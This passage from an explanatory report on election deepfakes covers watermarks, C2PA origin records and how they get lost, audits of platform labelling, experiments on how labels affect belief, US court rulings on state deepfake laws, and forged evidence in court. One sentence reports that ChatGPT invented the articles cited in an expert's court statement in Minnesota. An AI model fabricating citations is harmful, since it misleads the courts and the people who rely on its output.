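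The pattern also carries a short message that can help identify where the picture came from. A stronger pattern survives more editing and can hold a longer message, but is more likely to spoil the picture. Google tests SynthID against everyday changes such as compression. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and that they try to make attacks difficult and expensive. People can remove watermarks, and some generators never add them.

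Watermarks can produce far fewer false alarms than ordinary detectors. Gowal and colleagues compared several watermarks at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. On the imaginary platform with 99,000 real clips and 1,000 fakes, that rate would mean 99 false alarms instead of 4,950. But a decoder detects only its own watermark, so it would miss every fake from a generator that doesn't add that watermark.

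### How an origin record works

An origin record is a list of signed statements about a file, such as which camera or AI system made it and how someone edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include AI companies, camera manufacturers and news organisations. Companies usually call the records Content Credentials.

When a camera or generator creates a file, its software writes the statements and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed record of the change that refers to the old record. To check the file, software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature with the signer's public key, and looks up whether the signer is on a list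 of trusted organisations. If someone changed the picture without updating the record, the hashes won't match.

A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. A camera could sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing a deepfake, and a signed clip can still circulate with a false caption. The record is also easy to lose. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that taking a screenshot is enough to remove it.

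### From the generator to a social media post

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and checked that its origin record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". Reporters then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. According to their article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), no platform kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

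That test used a single clip, but together with other tests it shows where the information can disappear:

1. **Generation.** The version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor an origin record.
2. **Saving.** The Decoder, a technology news site, found that Sora's download button kept the record, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a clean file.
3. **Editing.** A screenshot or screen recording is a new file without the old record, and editing software that doesn't support the standard may drop it.
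4. **Reading.** Platforms look for different things. In March 2026, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram read ordinary photo metadata but not C2PA records, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's, which followed a different version of the standard.
5. **Display.** A platform may read the record and use it only internally, or put the label where few people look.
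6. **Reposting.** If the platform has stripped the record, anyone who downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere starts with an unmarked file.

Watermarks survive uploading better. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted AI-generated files on online platforms and then downloaded them. Most of the original marks were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect had survived. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded files.

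OpenAI now uses SynthID alongside Content Credentials and offers a public tool that checks for both. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

Origin records do not help with telephone calls, which deliver sound but no file. Even if the fake Biden recording had carried a perfect origin record, the voters who answered the phone could not have seen it.

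### How often platforms label AI content

Several organisations have tested platforms by posting AI-generated files and counting the labels.

| Test | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on each of eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files, five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
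| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 posts on four platforms | 36 (61%) |

In its 2025 audit, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only what users had made with its own tool. Pinterest did best, but labelled just 55 per cent of the test images. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, every platform had improved except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images.

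In September, Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues posted. That is probably a real improvement, although the two tests used different generators and 17 files is a small sample. But YouTube, which had labelled everything from OpenAI in March, missed the one OpenAI video in September. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, even though it states in its policy that it reads C2PA records.

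These tests are easier than real life because the testers were not trying to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Among 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes under the European Union's definition, which also covers realistic fakes of places and events. Only 14 of the 43, or 33 per cent, had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could be between about 20 and 48 per cent.

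The deepfakes in the hand-checked sample had a median of 160,000 views, which shows that unlabelled fakes can reach large audiences. The median is a poor guide to how many views a typical deepfake gets, because platforms tend to recommend posts that are already popular. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if it had clear signs of AI generation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

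Many labels are also hard to see. In the full collection, 40 per cent of Instagram's labels and 18 per cent of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

### What labels do to belief and persuasion

There is little evidence on how many people notice a small label while scrolling. Experiments usually make the label hard to miss, so they measure how a label affects people who have seen it.

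*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post, with or without a label, containing a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. The effect depended on the label's wording. A plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, while a label in the second that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34.

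The plain label reduced people's willingness to share the post by only 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, and both reductions could be due to chance. People share things because they find them funny or agree with their politics, and knowing that AI made a picture doesn't remove those reasons.

Labels on video leave a good deal of the damage in place. For the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, an actor played John Carter, a fictional local official who appears to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. The researchers also made a deepfake version with another actor's face. A comparison group saw the real video with noise covering the confession. In the second of their three experiments, these were the shares who judged Carter guilty because of what they had seen:

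| What participants saw | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning that this video was a deepfake | 47.1% |
| Video with the confession obscured | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence: (86.5 − 47.1) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4) = 0.52. Disbelief in the warning explains only some of the remaining influence. In each of the three experiments, 45 to 54 per cent of the warned participants who said the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. This group seems to have included people who answered only "maybe" when asked whether the video was a deepfake.

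The fictional setting is a bigger weakness. John Carter doesn't exist, and participants had almost nothing to go on except the video. Some may have accepted it as part of the story, the way a cinema audience accepts that a character committed the crime on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out, though nothing in participants' written explanations suggested it.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave participants more information. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Even when participants were also told that the witness had fraud convictions,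 the effect was only halved. The politician was still fictional, and voters who already know a candidate may find it easier to dismiss a fake. On the other hand, the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and few real labels get that much attention.

Labelling a written argument as AI-generated seems to make almost no difference to how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error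 rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

Readers may be sensible here, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A recorded confession, however, is worthless as evidence if the confession never happened. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected any factual errors and chosen subjects few people had firm views on. The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more trustworthy than an ordinary label would.

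Other research finds that labels lower people's opinion of AI text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative British sample, a label made people rate text as less accurate but had limited broader effects. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the result of Gallegos and colleagues, because someone can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it.

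### Unlabelled fakes and honest uses of AI

If viewers get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine. Fact-checking researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

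Höltervennhoff and colleagues looked for a similar effect with AI labels. They showed 24 news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half of the claims were true and half were false, and half of the images were made by AI and the rest by people. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on the AI images, and for the last group the researchers deliberately got a third of the labelling wrong.

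Labels slightly helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, raising accuracy on those claims from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. But labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, people who saw labels were marginally worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and no label as "true", and they kept relying on the labels even in the group where many labels were wrong.

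This matters for elections because cheapfakes never get an AI label and, on current evidence, most deepfakes on risky subjects don't either. Suppose platforms label a third of deepfakes and each label reduces the share of viewers deceived by 2.8 points, as in this experiment. If every fake gets the same number of views, labelling would increase the total number of people deceived once the unlabelled fakes gained more than:

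2.8 × (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1.4 points

A gain that small would be hard to detect in most experiments. The risk shrinks as platforms label more of the fakes. If they labelled 90 per cent, the unlabelled ones would have to gain about 25 points.

Warnings may instead make people more doubtful in general. In the hit-and-run experiments, people who had seen the warning also trusted the voiceover less. Wrong labels do more direct damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the genuine video of John Carter was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of it fell from 90 to 66 per cent. A false label from a platform could therefore help a guilty politician in much the same way as a false denial.

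Honest users of AI also lose readers' trust when they label their work. Altay and Gilardi found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) that readers doubted labelled headlines even if they were true or a person had written them, because readers assumed that AI had done everything. But an explanation can help. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which people reacted better to AI-made news images if the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy, although they still trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs.

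A candidate who has lost his voice and openly uses a clone of it would therefore lose some credibility, while a forger avoids this loss by leaving off the label. That may be one reason why only 27 per cent of the known AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms carried a disclaimer. More specific labels would reduce the loss of credibility. Voters would learn much more from "The candidate wrote these words and AI reproduced his voice" than from "AI-generated", which applies equally to an invented confession.

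### Marking fakes or proving what is real

Marking fakes depends on the people who make them, and a determined forger can choose a generator that adds no mark. Broadcasters, campaigns and election offices, however, want the public to believe their genuine recordings, so they have good reason to use cameras that sign footage and to keep the records of its origin intact. Signed footage would also make it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake.

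The difficulty is what people will conclude about genuine footage without a record. Suppose a viewer thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, and no fake ever carries a valid record. If 20 per cent of real clips have records, the chance that a clip without one is real is:

(0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 1) = 0.44, or 44 per cent

If 90 per cent of real clips have records, the chance falls to 9 per cent. A missing record means very little today, but as records become more common, people will reasonably become more suspicious of clips without them, including footage from older phones and clips whose records a platform has stripped. Arosha Bandara of Britain's Open University, who studies labelling, told The Washington Post that the danger was a world in which people have to mistrust all video until someone authenticates it.

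Official sources are the easiest place to start. If RTÉ had signed all its bulletins, a fact-checker could have quickly seen that the false report of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal had no valid signature. Facebook users would have benefited only if the platform had kept and displayed signatures, and if users had known to expect one from RTÉ.

A secret recording is much harder to authenticate with an origin record, because the leaker may need to remove any record that could identify the device or its owner. The politician on the recording can then cite the missing record as a reason to doubt it, even though the recording is real.

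## United States election laws and the free speech rulings on them

By March 2026, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in elections, and reports later in the campaign counted 30 states that required some kind of label. Federal judges have ruled against two such laws in California and one in Hawaii. Minnesota can still enforce its ban because its challengers lost on procedural grounds, so no court has yet decided whether the ban violates freedom of speech.

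### Bans, labels, lawsuits and duties on platforms

Texas passed the first ban on election deepfakes in 2019. The law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election with the aim of injuring a candidate or influencing the result. Minnesota's 2023 ban covers audio and images as well as video and applies for at least 90 days before an election. A state or local candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or the office, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

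Other states allow deepfakes in campaign material but require a label. Florida requires one on political advertisements that show a real person doing something that never happened, if the sponsor means to harm a candidate. Wisconsin requires campaign committees to label synthetic audio and video, with a fine of up to $1,000 per violation. That fine would hardly deter a sponsor who spends hundreds of thousands of dollars on an advertisement.

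California tried two further approaches in September 2024. One law, AB 2839, let people who received a deceptive deepfake sue whoever had distributed it. The other, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label such material.

Texas's 30-day ban did not cover the best-known deepfakes of the state's 2026 Senate race. For the 3 November election, it began on 4 October. Ken Paxton's advertisement showing James Talarico with a crayon and a Bible appeared in early September, and two other prominent deepfakes of Talarico dated from March and June. A 90-day ban would have started on 5 August, and the 120-day period in California's AB 2839 (Ballotpedia, *AI deepfake policy in California*) would have started on 6 July. Either would have covered Paxton's advertisement but not the two earlier videos.

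A short pre-election ban makes sense for last-minute fakes, but it doesn't stop a campaign from paying to show one all summer. A longer ban is harder to defend in court because it restricts more political speech.

### When the government may punish a lie

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal and state governments to restrict freedom of speech. A law is "content-based" if its application depends on what somebody said. Courts judge most content-based laws on protected speech by a test called strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way of serving it. If a state banned false claims about polling dates, for example, a judge would ask whether texting every voter the right date would work as well.

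Many lies are protected speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have won the Medal of Honor. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, had made that claim at a public meeting. Six of the nine justices voted to strike down the law, though two of the six applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny.

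The government can still punish lies that cause certain harms the law has long recognised. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result, and defamation requires damage to a particular person's reputation. Election deepfakes fit these categories poorly, because a voter who believes one usually loses no money, and much of the possible harm is to the electorate as a whole. A candidate can sue for defamation, but only over something viewers would take as fact.

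### Section 230 and the law on platforms

Platforms have a separate defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone defames a candidate on Facebook, the candidate can sue that person but generally can't sue Facebook. Section 230 also overrides any state law inconsistent with it.

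AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. Platforms had to give Californians a way to report deceptive deepfakes and reply to each report within 36 hours. Within 72 hours, they had to remove fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and fakes of officials likely to undermine confidence in an election result. They had to label some other deepfakes. Candidates and officials could go to court if they disagreed with a platform's decision.

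X and the video platform Rumble challenged California's deepfake law. In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled that Section 230 overrode all of it, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). He reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do, adding a label is similar to editing, and the reporting system existed only to support the removal and labeling duties.

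He also thought the law nearly impossible to obey. At least 866 people would count as candidates in California in 2026, and a platform would have to know what each had and hadn't said, which no detector could determine. X alone received about 224 million user reports worldwide in the first half of 2024, on all subjects, or about 1.2 million a day. Cahill Gordon & Reindel (2026), X's lawyers, point out that nobody could sue over a wrongful removal. A platform that was unsure whether a video was genuine would therefore have had good reason to delete it, even if it was.

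California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, to restore AB 2655. It argues that the law doesn't make platforms monitor what users post, because they only have to act on reports. But the law also required them to find and remove copies of anything they had already taken down. California's other main argument is that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice, so a penalty would punish them for disobeying the law, not for an editorial decision. If the court accepted this, any state could get around Section 230 by making removal compulsory. The Ninth Circuit has held since 2009 that removing content is part of publishing, so California will probably lose unless the court narrows its earlier decisions.

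California filed the appeal on 19 September 2025, and both sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept up to date by one of the challengers' legal teams, listed no oral argument or ruling as of August 2026. California has meanwhile agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online platform. That agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit overturns the ruling on Section 230, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

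### Why Mendez struck down AB 2839

The challenge to AB 2839 began with a parody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put the word "parody" in the title, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was a parody, and it drew more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal and signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 that September.

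AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take as authentic and that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label. Kohls sued, and so did the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a lawyer who wanted to share such material. Mendez ruled for them and explained why in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

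California accepted that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez objected to the law's focus on elections and also found that it discriminated by viewpoint. It allowed lawsuits over deepfakes that made a candidate look bad, such as by kicking a dog, but not over flattering ones, such as the same candidate rescuing a child from a river. It also set easier rules for broadcasters and for candidates who posted fakes of themselves than for ordinary users. Covering flattering fakes too would have fixed the viewpoint problem but restricted even more speech.

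California compared the banned material to fraud and defamation. Judge Mendez replied that AB 2839 required no proof that anyone had relied on a fake or been harmed by it. Defamation law also limits who can sue, whereas AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive video seek damages, even from a person who had only reposted it. A candidate's supporters could have used that provision to file many lawsuits against a critic.

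Mendez did agree that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He accepted evidence from the state's expert that deepfakes can influence voters, and cited the New Hampshire robocall as an example. In the AB 2655 case, the challengers' expert, Christopher Lucas, who had helped run the Elizabeth Warren experiment, called concern about deepfakes "speculative".

California lost because it had not shown that less restrictive methods would fail. Mendez suggested fact-checking, public education, lawsuits under existing law for defamation or invasion of privacy, and a law limited to false statements about how to vote. The state's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast to counteract. The challengers' expert replied that X's Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts, already work on a large scale.

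The experiments on warnings support California's case more than the ruling suggests, because deepfakes still influenced viewers who knew they were fake. Lawsuits are also slow, and the New Hampshire voters waited 22 months for their judgment. But California had to prove that its ban was necessary, and Mendez found that it had not explored the alternatives first. A ban would also do little to stop forgers who are anonymous or abroad.

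California argued that AB 2839 did not cover obvious parody because nobody would take it as an authentic record. That was hard to reconcile with the state's earlier statement that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the video, which helped persuade Judge Mendez that the law was also too vague.

California also argued that satirists could simply add the label, as campaigns disclose who paid for an advertisement. Mendez answered that the required text was so large that it would often fill the screen, and that a compulsory label would "kill the joke". When California offered to drop the size requirement, Mendez replied that the law would then require labels from satirists but not from people who seriously meant to deceive.

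His order protects only the people and companies that sued. Another Californian facing a claim under AB 2839 could cite his reasoning, but a different judge would be free to reject it. Alliance Defending Freedom lists only questions about AB 2655 in the pending appeal, so the Ninth Circuit may not rule on AB 2839.

### The ruling in Hawaii

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law, Act 191, for similar reasons on 30 January 2026. The law banned the reckless distribution of "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or changing how people voted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). As under AB 2839, the risk alone was enough to break the law. The Babylon Bee sued in this case too, and Park found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, The Washington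 Times (2026) reported. She permanently barred the state from enforcing it. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

Hawaii is also in the Ninth Circuit. If that court decides California's appeal on Section 230 alone, the ruling will not settle anything about laws like Hawaii's, which applied to people who distributed deepfakes.

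### Minnesota's ban remains in force

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's copy of the Harris video. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. A district judge refused in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota, upheld that decision on 9 February 2026.

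The Eighth Circuit held that Kohls could not sue. The law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, and the court reasoned that Kohls had nothing to fear from it because he labelled his videos as parody. Franson could sue because the copy she shared had no label. But she had voted for the law and waited 16 months after it passed to sue, so the court saw no urgency that would justify an injunction.

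Under this reading, the same video can be legal when posted from one account and possibly criminal when posted from another. Minnesota's law punishes only people who know or should know that they are sharing a deepfake and who intend to injure a candidate or influence the election, but many people who share political parody hope to influence an election. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) petitioned for a rehearing, objecting that the word "parody" was only in the title of Kohls's video and that the law has no exception for such labels. The court refused to rehear the case.

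Minnesota has also lost some of its evidence on whether correcting a fake can protect voters. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the state submitted a statement by Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception, arguing that such counter-speech is not enough. The statement cited articles that ChatGPT had invented, and the district judge excluded all of it.

X sued Minnesota separately in 2025. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that the judge paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended, but let the company argue that Section 230 overrides the law. That argument failed in December. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X had no evidence that it spreads deepfakes with the intent to influence an election, so the judge saw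 no sign that X was likely to break the law. By August 2026 the Kohls case was on hold so the court could consider handling it together with X's.

When a court reaches the free speech question, Minnesota will have some advantages over California. Its law requires intent to influence an election or injure a candidate, and it isn't limited to fakes that make a candidate look bad. But it is still a content-based ban on political speech, and it carries criminal penalties.

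### Narrower laws that might survive

Mendez suggested that California could ban demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Such a ban would cover a deepfake announcing that the polls had closed early. Until August 2026 it looked fairly safe, because the Supreme Court had written in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

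A second Eighth Circuit case then made it less certain. Another Minnesota law bans knowingly false statements intended to keep someone from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep saying that people with felony convictions can't vote until they finish their sentences. A state statute lets them vote once they leave prison, but the group believes that the state constitution does not. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge Stras (2026) wrote for the court that the ban could not be applied to this speech.

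The case did not involve AI, and the group was expressing a view about a disputed legal question rather than making a claim about a plain fact such as an election date. Much of the reasoning would still apply to a false date. Stras found no historical tradition of treating false statements about voting as unprotected speech, so even a ban on false dates would face strict scrutiny in the Eighth Circuit's seven states. He also thought Minnesota could have contacted the people concerned, since it had the details of everyone under supervision. Reaching the recipients would be much harder after a robocall to thousands of unknown voters two days before a primary, so a law limited to plain factual lies shortly before voting could still survive.

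A law against impersonation would focus on who seems to be speaking. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in court, compared AB 2839 to existing laws against posing as a government official, but conceded that it went further. A narrower law could ban using a cloned voice to impersonate a real person. This would cover the fake Marco Rubio messages and the Biden robocall, but probably not an attack advertisement that names its sponsor. The law should protect any real person, not only candidates, because the robocall's organiser argued at his trial that Biden wasn't a candidate in that primary.

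Mandatory labels on paid advertisements may have the best chance of surviving a free speech challenge. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring political advertisements to name their sponsors, applying a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. A similar rule could require a short, readable notice on every paid advertisement that contains a synthetic version of a real person, whether it flatters or attacks them. The rule would apply to many of the AI advertisements that ran without a disclaimer in 2026.

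Judge Mendez's ruling leaves some doubt about whether even a rule requiring labels on paid political ads would be constitutional, because he wrote that laws compelling speech generally face strict scrutiny. His case, though, involved satire and a label so large that it could cover the picture. Such a rule would also not apply to deepfakes that politicians post for free.

### Federal agencies

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an artificial voice. A campaign therefore needs a person's prior consent before using an AI voice in an automated call to their mobile phone. Without consent, it can make up to three of these calls in 30 days to a home landline. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 each, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The Supreme Court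 decided in 2025 that district judges in these lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act, so a judge could rule that it doesn't cover AI voices, although a cloned voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" well.

The FCC's ruling applies only to telephone calls. In July 2024 the agency proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI content in political advertisements, but it did not adopt the rule before that year's election.

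The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined in September 2024 to write new rules on deepfakes. Instead, it issued an interpretation stating that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology is used. The ban prohibits federal candidates and their staff from pretending to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. It also prohibits anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money.

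A candidate's staff would probably break this rule if they cloned a rival's voice to announce that the rival had withdrawn. A prankster with no link to a campaign could release the same recording without breaking the rule, unless he asked for donations. The NRSC's Talarico video probably falls outside the rule too, because the committee isn't a candidate and published the video under its own name. Enforcement is another weakness, because the FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and it lost that quorum in spring 2025.

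### Congress and the states

Several bills would go further. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, whose sponsors include Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would ban deceptive AI media of federal candidates and let those candidates sue. Another Klobuchar bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would require labels on political advertisements. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed an AI Ads Act.

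Some Republicans have instead tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, broad enough to threaten rules on deepfakes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Against a deepfake ban, it could use the arguments Kohls and X have already made.

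Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which makes a federal rule on deepfakes more likely and a law that simply blocks state rules less likely. Trump could still veto any bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each house required to override him. Republican groups paid for most of the known AI advertisements in 2026, which gives the party a reason to oppose a federal rule. But Republicans have also been targets, including John Cornyn in his primary against Paxton.

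Congress could avoid the conflict with Section 230 that defeated AB 2655, because it can write exceptions to that law or impose duties on platforms itself. The Take It Down Act of 2025 already requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. A federal ban worded like AB 2839 would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and would probably fail for the same reasons. A federal labeling requirement for paid advertisements would be easier to defend, and it would cover the 20 or so states that don't have one.

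## Forged recordings as evidence in court

Courts settle some disputes that voters and fact-checkers can't, including who won an election. A losing candidate who challenges the result may offer a forged recording, made for a few dollars, as proof of fraud. A court can go wrong by accepting a fake or, as GPSolo's *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration, and Mediation* (2026) also warns, by dismissing real footage as fabricated. Unlike the public, a judge can hear witnesses under oath, order someone to hand over the phone that held a recording, and punish people who submit forgeries. But the Federal Rules of Evidence date from 1975, when few people could forge a convincing recording.

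### How a recording gets to a jury

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires anyone who offers an item as evidence to show that it is what they claim it is, which lawyers call authentication. Many state courts have similar rules.

Suppose a candidate in one of those states loses a county race by 40 votes and sues the county. He offers as evidence a voicemail in which the county's election clerk seems to tell an employee to throw away a batch of postal ballots. One of his supporters made the recording with a voice-cloning service, but the candidate believes it is real.

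To get the voicemail before a jury, the candidate needs "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the clerk left it. This is a low standard, as Furman explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the voicemail genuine. She may have to admit it even if she doubts it, because the jury makes the final decision.

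The rule lists several ways to meet the standard, including testimony from someone who recognises the voice. The witness doesn't have to be an expert but must have heard the clerk speak before. The candidate calls a former employee of the clerk, who listens to the voicemail and sincerely identifies the voice as his. Most listeners can't tell a good clone from the real speaker, so she could easily make this mistake.

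The clerk then testifies that he never left the message. His denial doesn't normally keep the voicemail out of evidence, because the jury decides which witness to believe after hearing the voicemail and any experts. The voicemail must also satisfy other rules, such as the hearsay rule, which usually allows what a party's own employee said about his work.

Delfino (2025), a law professor who has proposed her own change to Rule 901, argues that witnesses and metadata (the technical details stored with a file) may not be enough to detect AI manipulation.

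In many states, a judge hears election challenges without a jury and decides both whether to admit a recording and whether to believe it, so the low standard for admission matters less. The same is true of many family cases. ABA Journal reports an example from a legal technology conference, in which a husband in a domestic assault case brings a recording of someone threatening him. The conference speaker thought a judge would consider the recording "probably valid".

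### The forged witnesses in *Mendones*

The best-known deepfakes in an American court were crude ones filed in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute. In March 2025 the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial and filed videos and images in support. She suspected that generative AI had created or altered nine of the exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

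Three exhibits supposedly showed the same woman, Geri Haas. One looked like a real interaction, but in the other two her face lacked expression and the footage looped, according to passages of the ruling that EDRM quotes. Legal Futures reports in *The next frontier of AI in the courts* that Kolakowski also described the speech as monotone, without pauses where a listener would expect them. At a hearing in June, the plaintiff Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them.

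Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not dismiss the case, and on 9 September she dismissed it. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that in November she refused to reconsider.

A newer video generator might have avoided the looping and the blank face, but it could not have produced a living witness for the judge to question. Being able to question witnesses gives courts an advantage over social media, but only when someone thinks to ask for the witness. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* sensibly describes the case as perhaps one of the first of its kind, "or at least one that was caught".

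### How often judges meet the problem

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked all federal trial judges whether anyone had challenged evidence before them as a deepfake. Furman reports that 931 judges (45 per cent) replied, and that only 15 of them (1.6 per cent) had faced such a challenge. Confirmed forgeries must be rarer still, since some of the challenged items were probably genuine.

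The survey would miss any fake that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, where Furman expects more of these disputes to appear, for example in family cases.

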